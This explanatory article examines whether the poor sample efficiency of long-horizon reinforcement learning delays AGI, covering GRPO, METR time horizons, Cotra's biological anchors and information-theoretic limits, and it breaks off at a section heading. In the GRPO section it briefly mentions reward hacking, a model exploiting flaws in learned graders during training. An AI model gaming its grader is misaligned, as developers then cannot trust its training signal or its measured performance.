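# Sample efficiency of long-horizon reinforcement learning as a constraint on AGI timelines

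## What long-horizon training is, and the argument that it delays AGI

Long-horizon reinforcement learning trains AI models on tasks that take many steps. The model attempts a whole task, a grader checks the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make whatever led to success more likely. AI companies first used this method to build reasoning models, training them on mathematics problems and programming puzzles. They now apply it to longer and longer tasks, such as software engineering that takes a skilled person hours.

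Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work at least as well as people. Much of that work consists of projects that last weeks, months or years, so long-horizon training matters for forecasts of when AGI will arrive. An episode is one complete attempt at a task during training. On a project that long, each episode would use a great deal of computation and might end in a single grade of pass or fail. Some forecasters therefore conclude that AGI will arrive later than the recent pace of progress suggests. Their argument depends largely on sample efficiency, or how few episodes a model needs to reach a given skill.

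### How a language model learns

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model works through a huge body of text and, at every position, assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The training algorithm compares those probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to improve the prediction. Every token of text therefore supplies a correction. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A person takes in roughly 200 million tokens of language by adulthood.

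Reinforcement learning starts from the pretrained model and changes where the correction comes from. Nobody supplies the right next token. The model produces a complete attempt of its own, and a grade arrives at the end. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a full account of the procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model R1-Zero learned to reason through a loop of four steps:

1. The model receives a question and produces 16 separate episodes. Each is a chain of reasoning that ends in an answer, up to 32,768 tokens long (65,536 in the last part of training).
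2. A grader scores each episode. For mathematics, a program checks the final answer against the known one. For programming problems, it runs the model's code against test cases. The model also earns a reward for laying out its response in the required format.
3. The algorithm compares each score with the average of the 16.
4. The algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in episodes that beat the average, and lowers the probability of the tokens in episodes that fell below it.

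DeepSeek ran this loop on 32 questions at a time, with 16 attempts at each, so each update used 512 episodes. The full run had 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million episodes. Over the run, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Researchers call methods of this kind policy gradient methods. The policy is the model's rule for choosing its next token, and the gradient is the direction in which to move the parameters so that the average reward goes up. DeepSeek's version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its central quantity is the advantage, which measures how much better an episode did than the others in its group:

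advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that 4 of 16 episodes succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only 1 of the 16 succeeds, its advantage is about +3.87. GRPO also limits each update by clipping the gain from any large change in probability and penalizing drift from a reference copy of the model.

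An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also trains a second model, called a value model or critic, to estimate partway through an episode how well it will end. DeepSeek dropped the critic in GRPO because it is usually about as large as the model being trained, and because it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO often runs with far more attempts per question than other methods, since an attempt's advantage depends entirely on comparison with the other attempts at the same question.

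*FIPO* (2026) notes that GRPO also gives every step of an episode the same credit. A 30,000-token episode may succeed because of one good idea and despite several bad ones, but GRPO reinforces them all equally. Working out which steps caused the outcome, known as credit assignment, gets harder as episodes get longer. *DeepSeekMath* explored one remedy, process supervision, in which another model scores each step of the reasoning. However, DeepSeek used no learned graders for R1-Zero because it had found that a model tends to exploit the graders' flaws during large-scale training, which researchers call reward hacking.

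*RePO* (2025) observes that when every episode in a group gets the same grade, all the advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from that group. This tends to happen when a task is far too easy or far too hard. The pass rate, the share of episodes on a task that succeed, therefore can't be too close to 0% or 100% if the model is to learn. This is partly why pretraining comes first. Companies also add an intermediate stage, mid-training, in which the model predicts tokens in text that resembles the tasks ahead. According to the blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), mid-training serves to raise the pass rate enough for reinforcement learning to start and to leave reinforcement learning with less to change in the model.

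To train models for office and software work, companies use RL environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and an automatic grader, because a list of questions with known answers is not enough. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of firms that build these environments, for instance to teach a model to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. An episode in such an environment includes both reasoning and actions, such as opening files and running programs.

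### Three things called "horizon"

Writers on this subject use the word "horizon" for three different quantities, and a task can be long on one and short on another.

Episode length, the number of tokens or steps the model produces before the reward arrives, has grown quickly. DeepSeek capped episodes at 1,024 tokens in 2024 and allowed 64 times as many a year later. The philosopher Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), estimates that training on software tasks at the edge of a model's ability would take more than a million tokens per episode. Chengxi Taylor of the company General Reasoning, in AI Engineer's *Scaling to Long Horizons* (2026), suggests tens or hundreds of billions of tokens for work on the scale of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took years. Taylor's figure is an intuition that nobody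 has measured.

Effective horizon length is the amount of experience needed per training sample to tell whether a change made the model better. The concept comes from biological anchors, a framework that forecasts transformative AI by estimating how much computation its training would take. The forum post *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* describes effective horizon length as a multiplier that can have a big effect on forecasts. It can differ from episode length. A pretraining document may run to 10,000 tokens, but the model gets a correction at every token, so the effective horizon is one token. A reliable critic could likewise shorten the effective horizon of a long task without shortening the task.

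*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI-testing organization METR, defines an AI agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which the agent succeeds with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks and records how long successful attempts take. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts success from human time. METR's David Rein gives examples of these tasks in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. People take seconds to pick out the file most likely to contain a password, minutes to write a short script that processes a data file, and around eight hours to repair a neural network whose internal representations of words are in scrambled order.

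METR (2026) describes an AI's time horizon as the amount of serial human labor the AI can replace at a 50% success rate. The AI is usually much faster than a human, so one with an eight-hour horizon does not necessarily work for eight hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the step from 3 minutes to 30 on this scale is much easier for AI than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

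METR counts a task as long only if it can't be split into short tasks that people could do separately. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. Debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault is closer to a real multi-hour task. The measure becomes vague for tasks that take months or years. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most human work of that length involves other people, and METR calls speculation about such long horizons "fraught".

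### Three kinds of efficiency

Sample efficiency is how few episodes or examples a learner needs to reach a given skill. People do very well by this standard. Patel points out that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Compute efficiency is how little computation a learner needs to reach the skill, however many examples that takes. Information efficiency is the most bits a training signal can convey per token or per unit of computation, though a learner may gain far fewer.

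In a hypothetical example, two models of the same size learn to plan marketing campaigns and reach the same skill level. One trains on a few very long simulations and the other on many short ones. Each episode ends in a pass or a fail, which conveys at most one bit of information.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes needed | 100 | 100,000 |
| Tokens per episode | 100 million | 10,000 |
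| Total tokens | 10 billion | 1 billion |
| Most the grades can convey | 1 bit per 100 million tokens | 1 bit per 10,000 tokens |

Model A is a thousand times more sample-efficient, but training it takes ten times as much computation because each episode uses so much. It still learns the skill, even though its grades carry 10,000 times less information per token.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten updates, even though the grades behind those updates contain very little information. Its explanation is that most of the information in pretraining data is irrelevant to the task, while the few bits in a grade are all about success. This makes reinforcement learning sample-efficient compared with pretraining, but not compared with a person, since ten updates at R1-Zero's scale use 5,120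 episodes.

Poor sample efficiency does not settle how much computation AGI needs. One commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* believes that the brain learns from far fewer examples than current AI, but still estimates the computation needed for superintelligence mainly from how much computing the brain does.

### The argument in five premises

Several writers have drawn pessimistic conclusions from the way reinforcement learning works. Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative quotes Steve Newman on training models for work that lasts a month: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress." In *How well does RL scale?*, Ord (2025) also argues that reinforcement learning yields surprisingly little capability for the computation it uses, and that this "lengthens timelines". Patel finds it odd to expect AGI soon while placing great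 hopes in current reinforcement learning, because companies would have little reason to train in skills one by one if a human-like learner were close.

Set out in full, the argument from long tasks has five premises:

1. AGI needs competence at tasks that take people weeks to years.
2. A model must learn that competence from episodes of similar length.
3. Long episodes teach little per unit of computation.
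4. The resulting cost exceeds what budgets allow.
5. Sample efficiency will not improve fast enough to close the gap.

The conclusion is that AGI will come later than capability trends suggest.

In AI Engineer's record of the talk, Taylor adds two reasons for premise 3 besides the shortage of grades: longer episodes make the learning signal noisier, and they can leave training hardware idle until they finish. Companies can keep updating the model in the meantime, but the unfinished episodes then come from an outdated version. Taylor's team normally accepts a lag of up to eight updates.

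"Cost" in premise 4 can therefore mean calendar time as well as money. Training R1-Zero took 10,400 updates. If each update required waiting a week for its episodes, the same number would take 200 years. At eight updates a week, they would take 25 years.

Long-horizon training will delay AGI past the date implied by the current trend only if the slowdown it causes grows as tasks lengthen from hours to months. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated that AI time horizons were doubling about every seven months, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes continued fast progress. Training episodes were also getting longer during part of that period, so the trend already includes any slowdown they caused.

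### What happens if a premise is false

Premise 1, that AGI requires long tasks, would be false if nearly every month-long project could be split into pieces of a day or less that an AI could do separately. Training on month-long episodes would then be unnecessary, and the argument would have no bearing on when AGI arrives. To reject the premise on these grounds, a critic has to show that little human work is like METR's debugging example, which is hard to split.

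Models might instead learn long tasks from short episodes, which would defeat premise 2. Researchers call success on tasks longer than the training tasks "horizon generalization". If models could do tasks ten times as long as their training tasks, training on tasks of about 17 hours would prepare them for a working month, which METR counts as 167 hours. If generalization had no limit, the amount of training needed would not depend on the length of the final task. Long episodes could then be as wasteful as the argument claims without delaying AGI, because training would not require them. They would also be unnecessary if models learned to do long tasks from another source, such as demonstrations by human experts.

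Denying premise 3 has a more gradual effect. A grader might award partial credit at milestones, or a critic might judge progress midway, so that the model learned more from each long episode. Companies would then need fewer episodes, though each would still be expensive. The delay would shrink by an amount that depended on how much more the model learned.

If budgets turn out to be large enough, premise 4 fails and AGI arrives on trend, though the inefficiency makes it expensive. Patel argues that companies might pay because they can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions, so even "ludicrously inefficient" training can turn a profit. A defender of the argument could still reply that training would take too much calendar time, since more money does not make a single episode finish sooner unless it buys faster hardware or a faster simulation.

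If sample efficiency improved rapidly, contrary to premise 5, AGI would be delayed only until those gains arrived. Patel describes the AI companies' plan as automating AI research first, then having the automated researchers solve the sample efficiency problem. Reducing the compute needed per episode would also help, because it lowers the total compute needed for training, as using fewer episodes does. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, argues that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. If training costs fell in the same way, that would also weaken premise 4, since a budget too small for month-long episodes today could cover them later without growing.

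## Task length in the biological anchors forecast

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) gave the first numerical estimates of how much task length could delay advanced AI. Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, using the human brain as a guide to the system's size. She then estimated when cheaper hardware, better algorithms and bigger budgets would make it affordable.

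### The formula

For a neural network of roughly the brain's power, Cotra's estimate is a product:

training computation = F × H × K × Pᵅ

F is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the model performs per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much material as a person does in one second. Cotra's central value is 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, with a central value of 3 × 10¹⁴, and training them takes K × Pᵅ samples. Cotra sets α at about 0.8, based on how existing models behaved, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times as many samples.

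H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds per sample. Cotra defines it as the average amount of data needed to judge whether a small change helped or hurt the model. H is about one second for predicting the next word, but it might be years for running a company. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* traces the discussion of AI horizons back to this idea.

Cotra works through the example of a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. A person needs a few hours to get good at a new game, so Cotra sets H at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. She assumes a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with 3 billion parameters and an F of 10¹¹. With K at 1,700, the formula gives about 65 billion samples and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020. If each sample took 1,000 times as long, or about six weeks, the same model would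 need 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP and cost $200 billion.

### From seconds to years

H was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. She thought any value from one second to several years was plausible and divided that range into three hypotheses, each spanning a factor of 1,000. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a summary of the forecast, gives the weight she put on each hypothesis and her 2020 price of one dollar per 10¹⁷ FLOP.

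| Hypothesis | Range of H | Median H | Median training computation | Cost at 2020 prices | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ FLOP | $100 trillion | 20% |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | $300 quadrillion | 30% |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ FLOP | $1 sextillion | 15% |

Cotra gave every term a probability distribution, so multiplying the central values does not give the exact medians. She put most of the remaining weight on estimates based on the computation in a human lifetime, the computation in all of evolution, and the size of the human genome.

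The trends Cotra assumed, as listed by Astral Codex Ten, allow a rough calculation of how a longer horizon changes the date. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, and better algorithms halve the amount needed every two to three years. The largest training budget reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years. In 2025, $1 billion would buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms also take 2.5 years per halving, the short-horizon requirement would have fallen to 2.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP by that year, about 6,000 times more than the budget would buy. Together the three trends shrink this gap by a factor of about 2.5 a year, so the training run becomes affordable around 2035.

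Making the horizon 1,000 times as long makes the gap 1,000 times as wide and delays its closing by nearly eight years, to about 2042. Lengthening the horizon by another factor of 1,000 would add about 12 years, because by then budgets would have reached Cotra's ceiling of 1% of GDP and could grow only as fast as the economy.

Cotra's full forecast gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. When Astral Codex Ten reran it with mostly more pessimistic inputs, the short- and medium-horizon hypotheses still gave dates between 2030 and 2070. The long-horizon hypothesis gave only a 40% chance by 2100.

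### Why the horizon might be long

Cotra took long horizons seriously mainly because she thought a single transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Standard training is far less efficient. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 played the equivalent of 7,000 years, whereas professional players train for a few years. She doubted that researchers could soon write a learning algorithm as good as a human's, and expected them to use meta-learning instead, which trains a model on the task of learning itself.

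Evolution probably gave animals their ability to learn by selecting over generations that lasted months or years. Telling which of two models learns better might take a similar amount of experience. The models would have to run much faster than a person during training, or training would take too long.

She also saw several ways to shorten the horizon. Human experts could reward steps that tend to lead to later success, much as parents praise children for doing homework. Some long behaviors are also simple enough to learn from few examples. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's system played it well with a horizon of about two minutes, because its excellent short-term tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

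### A little long-horizon training

The most influential objection to long horizons is that H is an average, so it could stay short even for a model that learns to do long tasks. A company could do nearly all of the training on next-word prediction, where the horizon is about a second, and finish with a little training on long tasks. This would be enough if the early training gave the model most of the concepts it needed. Cotra took this possibility seriously, and companies now train language models in a similar way.

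Even a small share of year-long samples greatly raises the average horizon. If 1% of the samples are a year long, the average is at least 3.65 days, about 10,000 times the short-horizon median of 32 seconds. Year-long samples add no more than 32 seconds to the average only if they make up at most one in a million. The short-horizon median implies about 30 trillion samples, so this limit still allows about 30 million year-long episodes. The objection therefore succeeds if a pretrained model needs fewer than tens of millions of long episodes to learn long skills, and fails if those skills need a fixed percentage of all training.

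Cotra modeled a middle case in which horizons increase tenfold at each step and each takes a fixed share of the remaining training data. If 80% of the data goes to the shortest horizon, 80% of the rest to the next, and so on, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If the share is 20%, the average is 4.4 years.

One estimate of the saving used a formula from experiments in which models pretrained on text went on to learn computer code. For a task with a horizon 10 million times that of pretraining, making the model about 1,200 times larger and pretraining it more minimized the total computation, cutting it by a factor of about 17. That would save only a few years, but the estimate's author called it "super bogus", since nobody knows whether results about code apply to year-long tasks. A later section covers experiments with current language models, which are better evidence.

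### The argument from Atari

Another objection is that long tasks do need long samples, but a model might need very few of them. EfficientZero, released in 2021, reached human-level scores on Atari games after about two hours of play per game. In a discussion of brain-based forecasts, one participant treated those two hours as about 1,000 samples of seven seconds each and asked what it would take to learn a far longer task from the same number of samples.

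People spend at most about 10,000 hours on any one skill, so the participant allowed 20,000 hours per sample. A thousand such samples come to 20 million hours, about 10 million times the hours EfficientZero used. EfficientZero's training took one day on $10,000 of hardware. A project in 2030 with $10 billion of hardware, and 100 times as much computation per dollar, could run for 100 days and use 10 billion times as much computation in total. That would be enough to train a model 1,000 times larger on the 20 million hours.

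The weak point is the assumption that 1,000 samples would still be enough. A harder task may need a larger model, and under Cotra's formula larger models need more samples. A model with 1,000 times the parameters needs about 250 times as many, which would put the project over budget.

Critics also doubted that EfficientZero learns as efficiently as a person. It spends its two hours learning how the game responds to each action, then searches through possible moves. Cotra later argued that a person can learn that much by watching a game for 15 to 60 seconds, which would make EfficientZero much less efficient than a human. Others pointed out that it plans one time step at a time, whereas a person can plan a trip to the store without thinking about each muscle movement. Cotra said she would be more impressed by a model that learned to play a new game in a few hours after practicing on other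 games, or one that mastered language from as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime.

### Problems with measuring the horizon

Some readers could not tell what H measures. The definition refers to an amount of data, but Cotra gives H in subjective seconds, and in the formula it becomes subjective seconds per sample. To convert between data and time, a forecaster has to assume that the time a person would need is the right measure of a machine's data.

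Readers also disagreed about whether a horizon belongs to a task or to a training run. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained with a horizon of one token, but it could take in 2,048 tokens at once, so its tasks could have horizons of up to 2,048 tokens. If H describes the training run, a model trained with a short horizon may still be good at long tasks, and H alone does not show how hard those tasks are to learn.

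Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* examined whether forecasters could use H at all. The hypothesis is that, for a fixed model size, the computation needed to learn a task is proportional to its horizon. Running a company has a feedback loop up to 100 million times as long as balancing a pole on one's hand, so under this hypothesis it would take up to 100 million times as much computation to learn. Epoch found some theoretical support for this, because rewards that depend on a longer sequence of actions are noisier and so take more samples to learn from.

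Even so, Epoch tentatively concluded that the hypothesis is not much use for forecasting. Companies can train on easier or shorter tasks first, so a forecaster who uses the length of the final task will overestimate the training required. Measuring the horizon by experiment is also difficult, and expert teams had already made mistakes on similar measurements. Estimating it by reasoning about the task tends to give too long a horizon, since someone learning to run a company gets much of the useful feedback within days. The essay defended Cotra's wide range as hard to improve on, but leaned toward its shorter end because researchers had repeatedly found ways to turn long tasks into short learning problems.

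### An experiment with the horizon

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) measured the effect of the horizon directly in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*. They trained neural networks of many sizes from scratch on simple video games from the Procgen collection, a one-against-one version of Dota 2, and a toy task based on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Game scores do not rise smoothly with training, so the researchers rated each model by the least computation with which any model of its type could reach the same score.

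On this measure, performance improved predictably with model size and experience in all three settings, much as it does in language modeling. But the amount of training that made best use of a model of a given size was about 2,000 times as large on Dota 2 as on the digits. This supports Cotra's use of a multiplier that differs between tasks, though it does not show that the horizon caused the difference.

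Hilton and colleagues used the digits to isolate the effect of the horizon. The model names each digit and immediately receives a reward of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. Its answer has no effect on the next digit, so a perfect learner would use each reward to judge only the latest answer. They made the algorithm credit earlier answers as well, by adjusting how much later rewards counted toward each one. They varied this horizon, h, from 1 to 256 steps. A longer horizon made credit assignment harder without changing the model's task.

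Their theory predicts how much noise this adds to each update:

noise ≈ A + B × (h + 1/h − 2)

A is the noise in the task itself, and B measures the noise from giving credit to the wrong answers. The bracket is zero at h = 1 and approaches h as h grows. Doubling the noise doubles the number of samples needed to average it out, so that number should be a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to h.

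Suppose a task takes 1 million samples plus 10,000 for each step of horizon. Going from 10 steps to 100 raises the total from 1.1 million to 2 million, which is less than double. Going from 10,000 steps to 100,000 raises it almost tenfold, from 101 million to about 1 billion. A longer horizon adds relatively little to the total until the per-step samples outnumber the fixed 1 million. After that, the total rises roughly in proportion to the horizon, as Cotra assumed.

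The results largely matched the prediction. The number of samples needed to reach 99% accuracy rose linearly with horizon length from a fixed starting amount, though the fit was worse for short horizons and large models. Hilton and colleagues could not say whether realistic tasks ever reach the point where the fixed amount stops mattering.

The experiment also left out much of what makes long tasks hard. The model got a reward at every step, whereas a month-long project may end in a single grade. Sparse rewards could make long tasks require more samples than the experiment suggests. The model also never had to explore, because its answers did not affect what came next. The experiment's horizons differed by a factor of 256, while Cotra's short and long medians differ by a factor of a million.

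### Cotra's revision and the agents of 2026

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to 2040. She had previously pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, including science, but now thought automating most of AI research would be enough, since the automated researchers could develop the rest. Models could learn much of AI research from short-horizon training on code, without learning new skills as efficiently as people do. She had seen little evidence that models could now be trained to learn that efficiently with little compute, but no longer thought the first transformative systems would need to. She also gave more weight to a horizon of about one second, the value for a language model scaled up to the size of a brain. Marius Hobbhahn, who re-ran the forecast with different inputs in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, considered 2025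 to 2040 the most likely period.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reported that AI time horizons on METR's tests, which measure a task's length by how long it takes people, were approaching one day. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated that time horizons were around 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check.

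These agents needed far less computation than the medium-horizon hypothesis might suggest. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. According to Astral Codex Ten, effective computation, which counts better algorithms as extra computation, has grown 10.7-fold a year. Six years of growth at that rate gives about 10²⁹ FLOP, some 200,000 times less than the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴. The comparison does not refute the hypothesis, because that median was for a brain-sized transformative model, but it is strong evidence against the idea that a model can do day-long tasks only after training on a vast number of day-long samples.

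Progress on programming tasks is weaker evidence about horizons of months or years, because an agent can run tests every few minutes even when the task lasts all day. Redwood Research found longer time horizons on easily checked tasks, which fits this explanation. The long-horizon hypothesis remains most plausible for work in which nobody can judge a decision until months later, and for mastering a new field over months. Astral Codex Ten doubts that AGI requires horizons of years, since most human projects are shorter or can be split into shorter ones.

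Even if the long-horizon hypothesis is right, the delay may be smaller than Cotra's forecast implied. The hypothesis has a median computation requirement 10 million times that of the short-horizon hypothesis. Covering that gap would take almost 13 years if effective computation grew 3.6-fold a year, the rate Astral Codex Ten attributes to the original forecast, but about seven years if it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the difference between these rates comes from algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year rather than the roughly 30% Cotra expected. Seven years of 10.7-fold growth would also require several thousand times as much physical computation, so the delay would be longer if budgets or chip supplies ran out first.

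## How much a model can learn from one long episode

The usual argument for premise 3, that long episodes teach little per unit of computation, comes from information theory. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. When the receiver expects one answer more than the other, the answer carries less than one bit on average.

### Bits per token

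Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares the most a model could learn from each token in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. Language models have vocabularies of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, so identifying one takes about 16 bits. This falls to about 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is. Late in pretraining, the model can predict much of the text from context, and Ord estimates that each new token then provides about 3 bits.

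He checks this against GPT-4, which had roughly 10¹² parameters, enough to hold about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and was trained on roughly 10¹³ tokens. That is about 3 bits of storage per token. The match is only suggestive, because a model's capacity may differ from the amount it has stored.

A pass-or-fail reward conveys at most one bit, however long the episode. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each AIME problem, so Ord uses 10,000 as a round figure for reasoning models of that period. He guesses a million tokens for agents, based on METR's tests, in which OpenAI's o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people 1.5 hours. The last row below extends his calculation to a 167-hour working month, assuming that token use grows in proportion to human working time.

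| Training | Tokens per episode | Most bits per token | Shortfall against late pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining | n/a | 3 | n/a |
| Reasoning problems | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 30,000 times |
| Software tasks of 1.5 hours | 1 million | 0.000001 | 3 million times |
| Month-long projects | 110 million | 0.000000009 | 330 million times |

Ord's summary gives a rounder range of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* gives about 1,000 for episodes of a few thousand tokens.

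In Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, Steve Newman remarked on how slow it would be to learn one bit a month. He thought one bit per attempt was workable while most training tasks took seconds or minutes, but suggested that sample efficiency might matter more as tasks got longer. He also doubted that splitting a project into subtasks would solve the problem. A programmer who finishes one part of a large project understands the rest a little better, and a separate agent that forgets everything after each part would lose that understanding.

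The remark overstates the delay if taken literally. A company can run thousands of episodes at once and collect thousands of bits a month, and an AI may finish a month of human work in much less than a month. But each bit still takes just as many tokens, so the remark is a better guide to how much computation training needs than to how long it takes.

### What a pass or a fail is worth

Patel splits the problem in two:

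bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

A sample here is one graded episode. Longer episodes reduce the first term, since each one takes more computation. The second term depends on the pass rate p. A success carries −log₂ p bits and a failure carries −log₂(1 − p), so the average is

information per episode = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail result carries one bit of information when the pass rate is 50%. When the pass rate is 1%, a success carries 6.6 bits, but only one attempt in a hundred succeeds. Each failure carries about 0.014 bits because failure was already likely, so the average is 0.08 bits per attempt.

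| Pass rate | Most bits per episode | Expected successes in 512 episodes | Chance that a group of 16 all fail or all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 256 | 0.003% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 51 | 19% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 5 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.5 | 98% |

A million-token task with a 1% pass rate therefore yields at most one bit per 12 million tokens. The formula is symmetrical, so a model that succeeds 99% of the time also gets at most 0.08 bits per episode. Ord points out that this matters because many practical uses need success rates above 99%.

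Pretraining does not have this difficulty at low pass rates. If an untrained model has to guess one token out of 100,000, being shown the right answer gives it 16.6 bits of information, while being told only whether its guess was right gives it about 0.0002 bits on average. Patel argues that models spend most of their training at low pass rates, because each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computation. Readers objected that the known scaling laws do not describe pass rates this way, and that going from 90% to 99% may take as much computation as everything before it. His broader point depends only on the pass rate starting out very low on hard tasks.

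### Why low pass rates make updates noisy

The average hides a second problem, which is that the information arrives in rare lumps. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out how large an update GRPO makes from one group of attempts at a task. If k of G attempts succeed,

update = [√(k(G − k)) ÷ G] × (average direction of the successes − average direction of the failures)

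The "direction" of an episode is the change in parameters that would make that episode more likely. The multiplier in square brackets is zero when every attempt gets the same grade and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half succeed. With one success in 16 attempts, the multiplier is 0.24, so the model still takes a step about half the maximum size. But the direction of that step depends on a single success, so the update reinforces everything in that episode, whether or not it was useful.

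At R1-Zero's scale of 512 episodes per update, a 50% pass rate produces about 256 successes, give or take 11. A 1% pass rate produces about five, give or take two. At 0.1%, about 60% of updates would contain no successes, and most of the rest would contain only one. Training would then alternate between making no progress and shifting sharply toward whatever the one successful episode happened to do.

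More attempts per task reduce the noise but take more compute. Bay and Yearick calculate that a task with a 50% pass rate needs 11 attempts to get 95% of the average update that unlimited attempts would give, while a task with a 5% pass rate needs 69. They also applied their formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates, and found that a model would learn nothing from 44% of groups of eight attempts. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR (2026)* describes a training run whose pass rate fell to 2%, at which point 85% of its groups of eight gave no update.

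This waste grows with task length. Sixteen failed attempts at a 10,000-token problem use 160,000 tokens, but sixteen failed attempts at a month-long project would use nearly 2 billion. Companies can avoid some of this waste by ordering tasks from easy to hard, so the pass rate stays in a useful range.

### Tracing a result back to early steps

Credit assignment also gets harder as episodes get longer, and theorists disagree about how quickly.

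Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, treats a long task like a production line with one inspection at the end. Each stage blurs the difference between good and bad earlier work, so the evidence about a step shrinks by a factor η for every stage that follows it. With n samples and a starting signal of strength Δ², the final inspection gives usable evidence only about steps within a certain distance of the end. In simplified form,

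critical horizon ≈ ln(n × Δ²) ÷ ln(1/η)

In one of Emadi's examples, η is 0.85, Δ² is 0.2 and a factory tests 10,000 items, which gives a critical horizon of 47 stages. Testing ten times as many items would add only 14 stages, and doubling the horizon to 94 would take 2,000 times as many items. Running many attempts from the same starting point helps little, because their outcomes are correlated. Intermediate checks solve the problem, but the number needed grows almost in proportion to the length of the process.

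*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from a single total reward is no harder than learning from a reward at every step, apart from a factor that grows as a power of the task's length. In the paper's main bound, the number of episodes that guarantees a given accuracy grows with H³ × C, where H is the number of steps and C is larger when the training episodes cover good behavior less well. For example, if a good policy takes some available action 50% of the time and the model that produced the episodes takes it 1% of the time, C is at least 50. By this bound, a task with ten times as many steps and the same C could need up to 1,000 times as many episodes, which is a large increase but much slower than exponential growth.

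The two results are compatible because in Emadi's setting, C grows exponentially with task length. The practical question is therefore how often the model already does the right thing in the right situation. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning? (2025)* likewise finds that the pretrained model's coverage is essential for computationally efficient reinforcement learning.

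The damage from exponential decay is also limited. If the outcome contains almost no information about an early step, that step barely changed the model's chance of success, given how the model behaved afterward, so failing to learn it does little harm at that stage of training. The loss becomes serious when an early choice helps only a model that handles the later steps well, as a good software design might.

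### Large gains from few bits

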